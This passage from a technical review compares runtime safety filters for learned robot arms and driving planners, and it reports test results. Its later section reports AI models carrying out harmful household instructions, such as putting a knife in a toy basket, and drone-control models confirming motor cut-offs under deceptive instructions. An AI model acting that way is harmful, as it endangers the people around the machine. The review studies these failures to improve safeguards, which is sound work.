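| Agarwal: simulation, mostly moving obstacles | Cameras, every fifth step | 3,744 | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 2 ms, plus 3 ms every fifth step |
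| Agarwal: real SO-101 arm, moving obstacles | Depth camera, tracked | 16 | 11 → 3 | 13 → 11 | As above |
| Huang and colleagues: real Franka Panda, $\pi_{0.5}$ | Depth camera | 40 | 40 → 0 | 15 → 2 | Not given |
| Huang and colleagues: real Franka Panda, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 | Depth camera | 40 | 40 → 0 | 21 → 16 | Not given |

The percentages for *Your Model Already Knows* are averages over its groups of tasks. The last two rows each combine results from two tasks, for policies without the special training.

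### How the simulations count collisions

All the simulations in the table use or extend SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that Hu and colleagues built from an existing set of household tasks for a simulated Franka Panda arm. SafeLIBERO has 16 tasks, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet. Each task has two versions, with an obstacle, such as a milk carton, either near the target object or directly in the arm's path. Each of the resulting 32 scenes comes in 50 random arrangements.

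The benchmark's software records a collision if the obstacle moves by more than about a millimetre, whether or not the arm touched it. Agarwal compared these records with the simulator's log of contacts between robot and obstacle. Without the filter, 82% of the recorded collisions involved contact, but with the filter only 48% did. If only contacts are counted, the collision rate was 53.9% without the filter and 13.2% with it. The standard measure may therefore understate the filter's benefit, although a contact log can miss a held object hitting the obstacle. Neither measure includes force, and the simulated scenes contain no people, so the results can't be converted into a risk of injury.

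An attempt continues after a collision, so a robot can knock over a glass and still complete its task. The share of attempts completed without a collision is more informative. This share rose from 15.1% to 49.8% in Agarwal's rerun of AEGIS and from 18.3% to 54.4% in the rerun for *VLPSA*.

AEGIS's collision rate was also similar in all three trials: 31.1% in the original, 30.8% in Agarwal's rerun and 27.0% in the third, where the researchers told the filter which object was the obstacle. So the improvement doesn't seem to depend on one group's set-up. But all three groups used $\pi_{0.5}$. Hu and colleagues also ran a second VLA model, OpenVLA-OFT, but only without the filter.

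### Finding the obstacle and following it

Hu and colleagues attribute most of AEGIS's remaining collisions to perception errors, in which the software identified the wrong obstacle, misplaced it, or made its ellipsoid too small. Other collisions involved parts of the arm that the filter does not cover.

The 0.36 milliseconds in the table covers only the calculation of a safe command, not the time the vision-language model takes to name the obstacle or the detector takes to find it. In Agarwal's version, these two steps took about 1.1 and 0.5 seconds on a laptop. That is too slow to repeat at every control step, so if someone moves the obstacle, AEGIS continues to keep the arm away from the obstacle's old position.

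*Your Model Already Knows* replaces the vision-language model with the policy's own attention, the weights it gives to different parts of the camera image when it calculates an action. Each of the policy's many attention heads produces its own set of weights. The researchers compared the heads over four attempts and chose the one that gave the most weight to the object the arm was about to grasp or the place where it was about to put the object.

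At each step, the filter adds up this head's weights over each object for the last few images and divides by the object's area, so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size. The object with the highest score is the target, and all the others are obstacles. If no object scores clearly higher than the rest, the filter treats every object as an obstacle, which may stop the task. It is more dangerous if the wrong object scores clearly highest, because the filter then ignores a real obstacle.

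With still obstacles, the arm collided in 27.4% of attempts using the attention-based filter and 20.8% using a comparison filter that took the obstacle's exact position from the simulator. When the obstacle moved for 1.5 seconds during the attempt, the comparison filter kept using the starting position, and the arm collided in 70.8% of attempts, close to the 76.3% without a filter. With the attention-based filter, the rate was 26.9%. The published reduction of 43% is the difference between the two filters in percentage points. Compared with no filter, the reduction is 49 points.

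It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from reading the policy's attention, because the new filter also tracks every object with a separate image model, while the comparison filter tracks nothing. Agarwal's results suggest that tracking alone helps a lot. Agarwal's filter uses a vision-language model to name the obstacle once, then follows it with optical flow, which measures how small patches of the image shift between frames. It updates the obstacle's position four times a second but keeps its estimated shape fixed.

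Agarwal also measured how much protection is lost through imperfect perception, using an obstacle that moves 300 mm from its starting position and then stops:

| What the filter knows about the obstacle | Attempts with a collision |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
| Estimated shape and position at the start only | 30.3% |
| Estimated shape, position tracked by optical flow | 22.4% |
| Estimated shape, exact motion | 20.2% |
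| Exact shape and motion | 18.4% |

Perfect knowledge of the obstacle would therefore remove only another 4 points, so better cameras would not prevent most of the remaining collisions. Likely causes include the filter's failure to protect the elbow and upper arm, and its approximate prediction of how each part of the arm will move. Also, if no command satisfies every condition, the software sends the policy's original command to the arm, whereas the filter in *Your Model Already Knows* makes an emergency stop.

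An average collision rate can hide serious errors. In six of 624 attempts, the vision-language model gave Agarwal's filter a plausible but wrong object name, so the filter protected a different object. Detecting the obstacle again at regular intervals did not help. When the obstacle was still, repeated detection raised the collision rate by 8.8 percentage points because the estimated shape changed from one image to the next.

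The filter's benefit also depends on the size of the position error. When Agarwal shifted the ellipsoid by 25 mm, the filter kept 92% of its benefit, and at 50 mm it kept 73%. When the obstacle moved 50 mm and the ellipsoid stayed in place, the filter kept only 28%.

The moving obstacles in these simulations were slow. Agarwal's travelled at 0.05 m/s, covering about 1 cm in the quarter of a second between updates. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 40 cm in that time. The obstacles in *Your Model Already Knows* also moved more slowly than the arm. These results are therefore a poor guide to what happens when a person suddenly reaches into the workspace.

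### Protecting the rest of the arm and its load

Protecting more of the arm reduced collisions modestly. With still obstacles, the robot collided in 31.3% of attempts when Agarwal's filter protected only the hand and in 25.2% when it also protected the wrist and forearm. Task success fell from 65.6% to 61.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*VLPSA* reduced collisions much further, to 8.8%, compared with 27.0% for AEGIS under the same rules. Most of this gain came from protecting the object in the gripper; without that protection, the collision rate was 23.3%. SafeLIBERO's obstacles mostly stand where the hand and its load pass, so protecting the rest of the arm may matter more in a cramped workspace.

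Despite its extra protection, *VLPSA* completed 52.1% of attempts without a collision, no better than AEGIS at 54.4%. On tasks that vary the instruction, the two filters had similar collision rates (13.2% and 11.8%), but AEGIS completed 85.2% of the tasks and *VLPSA* only 57.8%.

Hidden obstacles and slipping loads still caused some collisions, even with noise-free depth measurements. On a real robot, the filter must also run quickly, which limits how detailed its map can be. Mapping the whole workspace at 1 cm spacing took 262 milliseconds, far too long for a fast control loop. The hardware version of *VLPSA* uses 3 cm spacing for most of the workspace and 1 cm only around the task, which cuts the mapping time to 8.5 milliseconds.

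### Tests on real arms

The evidence from real arms is much more limited. Hu and colleagues showed their filter working on a Franka Panda in a video but gave no trial counts. The hardware part of *VLPSA* is also a demonstration, in which a Franka Research 3 twice put a banana into a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The demonstration used two laser scanners and two stereo cameras, much more sensing than the other hardware trials used.

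Agarwal tested the SO-101, a small, low-cost arm, on four tasks, such as putting a sugar cube in a cup. During each attempt, a tester carried a bottle or box across the arm's path. The arm touched the obstacle in 11 of 16 attempts without the filter and in 3 of 16 with it. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in about one in 90 such experiments, according to Fisher's exact test. The arm completed 13 tasks without the filter and 11 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the tester moved the obstacle by hand, its path also varied between attempts.

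Huang and colleagues had a Franka Panda arm put a sponge into a basket and close a drawer, always with an object directly in the way. They made 20 attempts for each combination of task and policy. Without the filter, the arm hit the object in all 80 attempts. With the filter, it hit nothing in 80 attempts using the same policies or in another 160 using retrained ones. If these attempts were independent, zero collisions in 240 would put the true collision rate below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. But the attempts cover only two tasks, so the estimate may not hold for a cluttered workbench. The filter also prevented every collision in tests with obstacles of unfamiliar sizes, types and positions.

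### Why a filter can raise or lower task success

A filter can also help the arm complete its task, because a collision often ruins the task. An obstacle the arm knocks over may hide the target or block the way to it. In Hu and colleagues' trial, the success rate on the tasks that vary the instruction rose from 60.0% to 82.8% with AEGIS.

On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. As Li and colleagues warn, corrections can take the machine into unfamiliar situations. In these tests, the hand was sometimes higher above the table than in nearly all of the policy's training data, and the policy could then behave erratically. But task length alone does not determine the outcome. *VLPSA* reran AEGIS on the same long tasks, and success rose from 39.5% to 45.0%. The paper's own filter raised it to 53.0%.

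Their filter lowered success from 49.5% to 39.0% on a different group, in which the target object varies. In some attempts, the filter pushed the arm off its path and the policy then reached for the wrong object, which the filter blocked it from touching. In others, the arm was holding something and needed a long detour. The filter could not plan one because it only corrects the next movement, and the policy kept outputting unsafe movements.

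Agarwal's filter changed about a quarter of all commands, and the policy received no information about these changes until its next picture. With stationary obstacles, the share of attempts that ended with neither a collision nor a completed task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. A deployer would need to plan for such attempts, for example by having someone available to restart the task.

Some of the drop in success rate may not be a real loss, because the unfiltered policy completes some tasks after a collision. In the group of tasks where *VLPSA* lowered success by about 10 points, the share of attempts completed without a collision rose from 20.8% to 38.2%.

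#### Training a policy to cope with corrections

Huang and colleagues tried to help policies handle unfamiliar situations by changing their training data. Each policy learned a task from 200 human demonstrations. In the ordinary set, the person always took the direct route. In the other two sets, 150 of the 200 demonstrations were different. In one, the person took varied routes (curved, or shifted left or right) with nothing in the way. In the other, an object blocked the direct route, and the person went over it or around either side.

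| Policy and task | Ordinary training, no filter | Ordinary training, filter | Varied routes, filter | Obstacle avoidance, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Every attempt without a filter included a collision, so none of the successes in the first column were safe. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so small differences could be due to chance, but the improvement from 5% to 65% or more is too large for that.

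The benefit also carried over between tasks. When $\pi_{0.5}$ learned from 100 avoidance demonstrations with the sponge and 100 ordinary ones with the drawer, it succeeded in closing the drawer in 65% of trials with the filter on.

The filter was still needed after the new training. Without the filter, $\pi_{0.5}$ collided in 20% of attempts after training on varied routes and in 35% after training on obstacle avoidance. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates rose to 50% and 65%.

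Another option might be to recognise failing attempts early. *Your Model Already Knows* recorded the policy's attention in 80 attempts at long tasks with a filter running. In a random pair of one successful and one failed attempt, the successful one had more attention on the target early on 89% of the time. The paper did not test whether stopping attempts with low attention would help.

### LabGuard's box, joint margins and speed limit

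Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, tested a simpler kind of check in a simulated chemistry laboratory. A language model first translates written safety rules, such as which chemicals not to mix, into tests that a program can run on each action. The program also applies three fixed bounds to the arm:

- The hand must stay inside a box.
- Each joint must stay a set margin away from its end stops.
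- No joint may exceed 80% of its maximum speed.

The last bound cuts the longest braking distance by 36%, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The program steers joints away from their end stops and clamps their speeds. It does not solve a barrier filter's optimisation problem, and Yang and colleagues do not claim that it provides the same guarantees.

The best-known result is a fall in unsafe events from 39.5%, when a general language model translated the written rules into tests, to 23.8%, when the finished LabGuard translator did. The program ran the translated tests in both cases, so the comparison shows the value of a better translation and does not measure the effect of the three bounds.

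A separate experiment does test the bounds. The researchers chose a pouring task that tends to cause unsafe behaviour and a weak policy, trained by imitation with a method called ACT. They ran 30 attempts with each part of LabGuard on its own:

| Version | Completed tasks | Violations per attempt | Collisions per attempt | Commands changed | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 10% | 2.8 | 1.9 | – | 24.1 s |
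| Only the three bounds | 30% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.1% | 26.5 s |
| Full LabGuard | 40% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.2% | 27.4 s |

The bounds accounted for most of the improvement. But completed tasks rose only from 3 to 9 out of 30, which could partly be chance. The fall in violations is also uncertain. The main text describes the scoring as independent of the safety layer, but the appendix describes scoring by the same kind of rule checker that LabGuard uses, which would tend to favor LabGuard. The collision count may be a better guide. The experiment tested the three bounds together, so it gives no separate figure for the 80% speed limit.

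On 14 more ordinary laboratory tasks, the full system changed fewer than 0.5% of commands, and the average success rate rose on every task. The gains ranged from 0.6 percentage points for opening something to 13.4 for heating a liquid. Yang and colleagues give the number of attempts per task as 30 in one place and 90 in another, so it is hard to judge how reliable the smaller gains are.

### How much depends on the settings

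Researchers reported in October 2026 that all seven safety filters they tested on humanoid robots could fail when the settings did not suit the task. The trials on robot arms include similar cases.

Agarwal compared the new filter with OSCBF, an existing filter that represents the robot as a set of spheres and limits its motor torques. Agarwal ran OSCBF with its published settings and spheres, which stop short of the open fingertips. With still obstacles, the robot collided in 83.4% of attempts without a filter, 66.9% with OSCBF and 27.0% with Agarwal's filter.

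This does not mean that OSCBF's method is worse. In the test with an obstacle that moves 300 mm, representing the obstacle as a sphere instead of a fitted ellipsoid cut OSCBF's collision rate from 31.7% to 25.8%, which was not significantly different from the 22.4% for Agarwal's filter. A deployer who fits a longer gripper should therefore check that the filter's model of the robot still covers it.

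Changes to the policy can also affect how well it works with a filter. Agarwal cut the time $\pi_{0.5}$ needs for each chunk from 343 to 177 milliseconds by removing unused inputs and halving the number of calculation steps. In the 300 mm test without the filter, this had no significant effect on task success. With the filter, the collision rate barely changed, but task success fell by 4.2 points.

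## Controlled tests of checks on learned driving planners

As with robot arms, researchers test driving checks by running the same planner in a simulator with and without the check, and most of the evidence comes from these experiments. The driving results are harder to interpret because scores usually combine the check's effects on whether the car can physically follow the planned path, whether it avoids collisions, and whether it finishes its route. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that public papers on driving systems trained end to end mostly report better test results and rarely offer formal guarantees.

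### SafetyNet

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, combined a neural-network planner with a small set of rules. They trained the network on 300 hours of human driving. It outputs a jerk and a curvature for each moment, and a simple model of the car's motion turns these into a path, clipping any value beyond the car's limits. The rules then test the path for:

- feasibility, using limits on acceleration, jerk, curvature and how quickly the curvature changes
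- legality, such as stopping at red lights and stop signs, giving way and staying on the road
- likely collisions, using the predicted positions of other road users, the distance to them and the time left before contact

If the path fails any test, the software generates alternatives along the lane. These hold the current speed, keep a distance from the vehicle ahead or make an emergency stop. The software runs the same tests on the alternatives and picks the one closest to the original path among those that pass.

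Vitelli and colleagues compared the two versions in simulations based on 80 hours of recorded driving:

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much more slowly than the human did | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The planner alone had a collision about every 11 miles, even though the motion model already kept its paths within the car's limits. The rules prevented 95% of these collisions but made the car slow down more often. The collision rate with the rules may be based on only five or six collisions, if the car averaged 15 miles an hour and so covered 1,200 miles in 80 hours. The count also includes cases in which the car came within 5 cm of something without touching it.

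Vitelli and colleagues also used the system to drive a real car in downtown San Francisco. They measured how often the car took a fallback path, which does not show how many collisions the rules prevented. Niendorf and Agon (2021), in *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco*, reported that the learned planner had become the default on their company's test cars in San Francisco and Palo Alto, but gave no collision or intervention rates.

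### A guard with five rules

A more recent check works directly on the steering and pedal commands. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, added it to TransFuser v6, a model that drives using cameras, lidar and radar. They did not retrain the model. Each of the guard's five rules can limit either the pedals or the steering:

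| Rule | When it acts | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | A solid object is on the planned path | Blocks the throttle, then brakes if the gap becomes unsafe |
| Speed limit | The car is too fast | Reduces the throttle, then brakes gently if necessary |
| Red lights | The car is too close to continue safely | Brakes towards a full stop |
| Pedestrians | Someone is in the crossing area ahead or about to enter it | Slows the car early to give way |
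| Steering | The steering command is too sharp for the speed | Reduces the steering |

The guard combines throttle and brake into one number $u$, from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle. For a red light, it takes the distance $d$ to the stop line, less a buffer, and an assumed braking rate $a$. The highest speed from which the car can still stop is $\sqrt{2ad}$. If the car's speed is $v$, the rule requires

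$$u \le \frac{\sqrt{2ad} - v}{c},$$

where $c$ is a constant that sets how strongly the rule reacts. Suppose $d$ is 20 m, $a$ is 4 m/s² and $c$ is 5 m/s. The highest safe speed is then about 12.6 m/s. At 10 m/s, the rule allows just over half throttle. At 14 m/s, it requires $u$ to be −0.27 or lower, so if the model outputs a throttle of 0.4, the guard brakes at 27% of full strength instead.

The obstacle rule uses a stopping distance similar to the one in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. To avoid braking for every parked car, it checks only objects inside a corridor around the planned path, and it narrows the corridor if the model is already steering around an object.

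The guard sends the permitted command closest to the model's. Since each rule limits only the pedals or only the steering, this amounts to clamping the two values separately. The guard therefore does not limit the combination of braking and turning, although both use the tyres' grip.

#### Fewer collisions and more delays

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their main benchmark, Fail2Drive, has 100 pairs of short routes. The two routes in each pair contain the same hazard, one with familiar objects and the other with unfamiliar ones. They also ran Bench2Drive, whose scenarios are very familiar to the model. The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced for each violation.

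| Benchmark | Routes completed cleanly, without → with guard | Driving score, without → with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Fail2Drive, unfamiliar | 70.7% → 81.3% | 79.5 → 80.0 |
| Fail2Drive, familiar | 93.3% → 92.3% | 90.2 → 86.7 |
| Bench2Drive | 99.0% → 94.8% | 94.5 → 89 |

The published 15% improvement in success is relative and corresponds to 10.6 percentage points. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%, and with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. These percentages match 300 drives (100 routes driven three times), in which case collisions would have fallen from 19 to 9 for pedestrians, 45 to 23 for fixed objects, and 14 to 10 for vehicles. The drop in vehicle collisions could easily be due to chance.

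The guard also made the car slower. The share of routes with a penalty for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 points. The driving score penalises both delays and collisions, which is why it barely changed on the unfamiliar routes.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues took the Fail2Drive scores without the guard from the benchmark's public leaderboard but ran the guarded version themselves, so differences between the two set-ups may explain part of the change. They also give no error ranges.

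On familiar routes, the guard mostly hindered the planner, raising the share of failed routes on Bench2Drive from 1.0% to 5.2%. If that increase holds for familiar driving in general, the guard would raise the overall success rate only if more than about 28% of routes were as unfamiliar as those in Fail2Drive. A deployer might still want the guard, since a timeout is much less serious than hitting a pedestrian.

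One way to reduce this drawback is to make the check stricter only when the model is unsure. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) tested this on F1TENTH, a platform of small model racing cars. In familiar conditions, the cars matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed filter, and in unfamiliar ones they matched the safety of the strictest. The experiments are preliminary, and the method depends on the confidence score, so the filter will be at its most permissive if the model confidently misreads a dangerous scene.

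The guard also cannot plan a different route around a hazard, whereas SafetyNet's rules can choose another path. In one example, the model steered into the oncoming lane and the guard stopped the car there. The benchmark counts this as a timeout, but on a real road the car would still be in the way of oncoming traffic.

### What a kinematic check added to PlanRL

*PlanRL* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a check that ignores other road users. Its planner learns by trial and error in the CARLA simulator, which gives it exact positions. The planner chooses a forward acceleration and a sideways position to reach within one second, and conventional software draws a smooth path to that position.

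The check limits how far sideways the path may go. It assumes a maximum sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², so a car with no sideways motion can move at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times 1^2 = 1.5 \text{ m}$$

in one second. If the planner asks for 3.5 m, a full lane, the check shortens the move to 1.5 m.

A plan that passes the check as "feasible" can still exceed the check's own limit. A planned sideways move of 1.4 m passes unchanged, but the software then generates a path that also ends with no sideways motion. To follow that path, the car would have to speed up and slow down sideways within the same second, which requires a peak acceleration of about 8 m/s². The car may never reach that peak, because it replans several times a second.

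Lim and colleagues tested the planner without the check, with it, and with an additional rule for emergency braking. They ran each version three times and reported averages, shown here in that order:

| Benchmark | Successful routes | Average share of route completed | Collisions with vehicles per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard, 76 routes | 61% → 67% → 70% | 96% → 99% → 93% | 0.34 → 0.31 → 0.14 |
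| NoCrash, Town 1, 25 routes | 85% → 92% → 95% | 99% → 100% → 99% | 0.22 → 0.09 → 0.05 |
| NoCrash, Town 2, 25 routes | 76% → 80% → 84% | 87% → 95% → 91% | 0.50 → 0.58 → 0.36 |

The kinematic check raised success and route completion on all three benchmarks. Its effect on collisions is unclear, because they fell noticeably in one town but rose slightly in the other, and even the fall was not much larger than the variation between runs. On the Leaderboard routes, the car got stuck 0.04 times per kilometre instead of 0.21, which probably explains much of the improvement there.

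By contrast, the braking rule reduced collisions on every benchmark, by more than half on the Leaderboard routes, but the car completed less of its routes. Lim and colleagues attribute the lower completion to overly cautious braking.

### Why a path the car can follow may still be dangerous

Like openpilot's limits, a kinematic test ignores what is in the car's way. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *FeaXDrive*, training a planner to avoid curves that are too tight for the car or its speed. The share of scenes with such a curve fell from 7.51% to 0.13%, but the overall planning score, which covers collisions, progress and staying on the road, rose only from 86.56 to 86.57.

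Comparisons between planners give a similar result. Wang and colleagues' planner, with a further adjustment that keeps it on the road, produced infeasible curves in 0.88% of scenes, compared with 8.05% and 8.59% for two rival planners. All three avoided at-fault collisions about equally often, in 98.1%, 98.3% and 98.2% of scenes respectively.

Many of the violations were also probably harmless. Before the special training, about three quarters occurred below 2 m/s, where small irregularities between neighbouring points can look like a sharp bend. Removing these violations makes the path smoother but is unlikely to prevent a crash.

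A collision check is useful only if the car drives the checked path. If a path passes half a metre from a parked car but bends too sharply for the moving car to follow, the moving car may run wide and hit the parked one. A kinematic check therefore makes a collision check more reliable but cannot replace it.

### A runtime switch that never switched

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Scene Narration*, mainly tested a way to rewrite the text given to LMDrive, a VLA driving model. For example, the rewritten text links an instruction to turn left with the pedestrian crossing there. They also tested whether the rewriting works well alongside a runtime safety switch.

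Before a junction, the switch compares the direction of the planned path with the navigation instruction. It also detects when the car applies throttle but does not move. If the path and instruction disagree or the car is stuck, a rule-based driver takes over for at least about a second.

In 96 logged drives, the switch never activated. But the software around it also limited steering to 80% and throttle to 90% of their maximum at every step. Li, Zhang and colleagues separately tested a simple brake that activates whenever a collision is less than two seconds away at current speeds. Each row below compares the same model without and with the addition:

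| Model and addition | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score (1 = no violations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, switch | 32.5 → 34.1 | 48.3% → 45.5% | 0.729 → 0.785 |
| Retrained model, switch | 32.5 → 33.2 | 44.9% → 44.5% | 0.754 → 0.787 |
| Retrained model with rewritten text, switch | 40.5 → 35.7 | 51.9% → 48.6% | 0.789 → 0.754 |
| Retrained model, two-second brake | 32.5 → 22.0 | 44.9% → 33.7% | 0.754 → 0.658 |

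The small gains in the first two rows are within the margin of error. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower score in the third row to the fixed limits. They argue that the rewritten text led the model to steer more sharply around hazards and that the limits cut these manoeuvres short. This is plausible, since the switch itself did nothing, but they did not test a version without the limits. The 95% confidence intervals of the two scores overlap slightly, so the drop is likely but not certain to be real.

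The two-second brake did much more harm. It braked so often when there was no danger that the car got stuck and ran out of time. The infraction score also got worse, but it combines collisions with other violations, so it does not show whether the car crashed more often.

These results suggest that a fixed limit that rarely affects one planner can interfere with a better one. A deployer who updates the planner therefore needs to test the check again, even if the check hasn't changed.

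### Errors that the planner and the guard share

A guard may fail at the same time as the planner if both rely on the same data about the scene. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard takes detected objects, a map of the surroundings and the planned path from the driving model itself. If the model does not detect a red light, it may drive through the light, and the guard will have no data showing that the car should stop.

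A guard can be much less effective if it shares the planner's perception system. Suppose a planner wrongly drives through one red light in 1,000, and a guard misses one in 100. If their errors are independent, both fail at one light in 100,000. But if 80% of the planner's failures happen because their shared perception system missed the light, the guard misses those lights too, and both fail at about one light in 1,250.

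The guard is partly protected against this because it also uses radar to detect solid objects, whether or not the model recognises them. In one test, the model mistook a painted wall for open road and the radar triggered the brakes. But radar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, and the obstacle rule still depends on the model's planned path to decide which radar detections matter.

A planner given exact scene data avoids perception errors but can still collide. Lim and colleagues' planner received exact positions and hit other vehicles 0.31 times per kilometre on the Leaderboard routes, compared with 0.14 times when the braking rule was added. On Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes, one planner with exact data completed 95.3% cleanly. Another completed only 58.0% cleanly, fewer than the guarded TransFuser did with ordinary sensors.

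These comparisons involve different planners, so they do not show how much imperfect perception weakens a guard. The clearest test would be to run the same guard with both estimated and exact positions, as Agarwal did for a robot arm. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues did not measure perception quality, so their results do not show how many of the remaining collisions involved a hazard the model had missed.

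Li, Zhang and colleagues tested simulated perception errors, but only in the text given to the model. They added typical errors of up to 5 m to distances and left out up to 20% of road users, and the driving score did not fall. However, the model still had its cameras and lidar, so it could detect what the text left out. A guard with only one source of information would not have that backup.

### What simulated drives leave out

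SafetyNet's simulations treat the recorded output of the car's perception system as the real world. If that system missed a cyclist during the original drive, the cyclist is absent from the simulation, and driving through that spot does not count as a collision. The simulations therefore cannot reveal missed detections, one of the most dangerous failures that the planner and the rules share.

The simulation also hides some of the harm from false interventions. The other simulated vehicles can brake to avoid a collision, so a sudden, unnecessary stop may cause no crash. On a real road, the driver behind may be following too closely or not paying attention. The simulated vehicles also never leave their recorded paths, so none swerves into the car's lane in response to its actions.

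CARLA computes the car's motion, but Lim and colleagues note that it lacks the precise vehicle dynamics that some controllers need. A path the simulated car can follow may be too demanding for a real car with worn tyres on a wet road.

The results also don't show how many crashes a check would prevent per mile of ordinary driving, because Fail2Drive puts a rare hazard on every route and the routes average only 219 metres. Ordinary driving has far fewer such hazards and many more chances for the guard to brake unnecessarily.

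## Tests with harmful instructions: which dangers the checks catch

In the trials so far, the task was usually harmless and the danger came from how the machine carried it out. But a robot can also carry out a harmful task with slow, smooth movements. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) gives the example of a robot that may pour hot water into a mug but not onto somebody's hand. The arm could move in almost the same way in both cases. This is a semantic hazard, and most motion checks receive no information about what the robot is pouring or what it is pouring onto.

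### A knife in the toy basket

In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) gave harmful household instructions to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra while it controlled an SO-101, the low-cost arm that Agarwal also used. The three instructions were to put a knife in a toy basket, vitamins in a children's snack bowl, and chocolate, which is toxic to cats, on a cat's platter. Grover ran each five times.

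At each step, the control software sent the model two camera images, the joint angles and the instruction. The model could reply with new joint positions, report that it had finished, or give up. Its standing instructions said it could give up on goals it could not achieve, but did not mention goals it should not pursue. A motion check in the software clamped movements that were too fast or out of bounds.

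The model attempted all 15 instructions and completed four (27%): three with the vitamins, one with the chocolate and none with the knife. It gave up on the other 11 because it had trouble handling the object, never because of the hazard, so a more capable arm would probably have completed more. Grover also cites RoboHarm, an earlier test in which the same model refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions and carried out 60%.

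The model mentioned the harm in only 3 of its 464 replies. It wrote 44 cautious sentences, but 42 of them were about the robot's own movement, such as lifting the gripper so that the blade would not drag.

Ordinary limits on joint angle, speed and acceleration cannot identify this hazard. Suppose the arm carries the knife 30 cm to the toy basket at 0.1 m/s. All of those values could be identical if it carried a wooden spoon along the same path. A check that receives only those values cannot block the knife without also blocking the spoon.

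Tighter limits don't solve this. At half the speed, the knife still arrives, after six seconds instead of three. An installer could exclude the toy basket from the workspace, but then the robot could never put toys away. To tell the two cases apart, a check needs information about what the gripper is holding and who uses the place where the object will end up.

### Asking before the arm moves

In Grover's proposed check, the model receives the instruction and the camera images before the first movement and has to output whether it would carry out the instruction. If the output is no, the software stops the attempt.

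The model answered no to all 15 hazardous instructions, including the four it had completed when controlling the arm. It answered yes to all 15 harmless ones, such as putting gummy snacks in the bowl instead of vitamins. The answers were the same without the images. So the model could recognise these hazards, but during the trials the software had only prompted it for the next movement.

This test is very small. Grover gives a 95% interval of 80% to 100% for 15 correct answers out of 15, and 0% to 20% for false alarms. At a 20% false-alarm rate, a robot that receives 50 harmless instructions a day would wrongly refuse ten of them. Even these intervals may be too narrow for new tasks, because the 15 answers come from five repeats of three instructions. All three involve well-known dangers that are clear from the wording.

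Grover also ran the check on images recorded at the start of each trial, not while the robot was working, so the check may miss a danger that appears partway through a task. A simple safety reminder in the model's standing instructions might have worked just as well, but Grover did not test one. Because the same model plans and checks, any hazard it can't recognize is likely to get past both steps.

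A harmless instruction can also become dangerous because of how objects are arranged. Liu, Lei and colleagues (*EnvTrap*, 2026) trained a model to predict an action's consequences in such cases. The model cut hazardous outcomes by 76.3 percentage points in simulation and 62.9 on physical robots.

Learned checks like these can also make mistakes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which 13 vision-language detectors judged the outcomes of robot handling tasks. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. Judging an outcome differs from predicting harm, but the result is a reason not to assume a model's answer is reliable.

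### A danger that a map can define

It is much easier to stop a drone from flying out of its permitted zone. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) built a server that checks each command from a language model before passing it to a drone's autopilot. One of its checks is a geofence, a boundary on the map that the drone may not cross.

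Eleven model configurations were ordered to fly simulated drones to a point 50 km north, far outside the fence. Each configuration received the order five times with each of two autopilots, for a total of 110 trials. In 48 trials, the model declined and sent no command. In the other 62 (56%), it sent the command and the server blocked it, so no drone left the zone. Without this outside check, those commands would have reached the autopilot.

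The server could catch this danger because the command contained the target's coordinates and someone had already set the boundary in the same coordinate system. It only had to test whether the target was inside, and all its safety checks together took a median of 0.12 milliseconds per call. The result does not depend on the model, the wording of the order or the reason for it. Nobody can draw a similar boundary for "places where a knife could hurt a child" without first working out what each object and place is for.

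The target was also so far away that the trials provide little evidence about performance near the boundary, where wind or a position error could carry a drone across. In a few flights with real quadcopters in a netted cage, the server also blocked commands to cross a fence set just inside the net.

#### Where confirmation failed

In separate simulated trials with deceptive instructions, the server always enforced its limits on altitude, speed and position, but its confirmation step sometimes failed. Before a drastic action such as cutting the motors, the server describes the consequence and prompts the model to confirm. Some models confirmed, and the server then cut the simulated drone's motors. This step may catch an accidental command, but it doesn't stop a model that keeps following a harmful instruction. Ramos Silva and Burke suggest requiring a second confirmation through a separate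 channel, possibly from a person.

#### A fence for an aircraft that cannot stop

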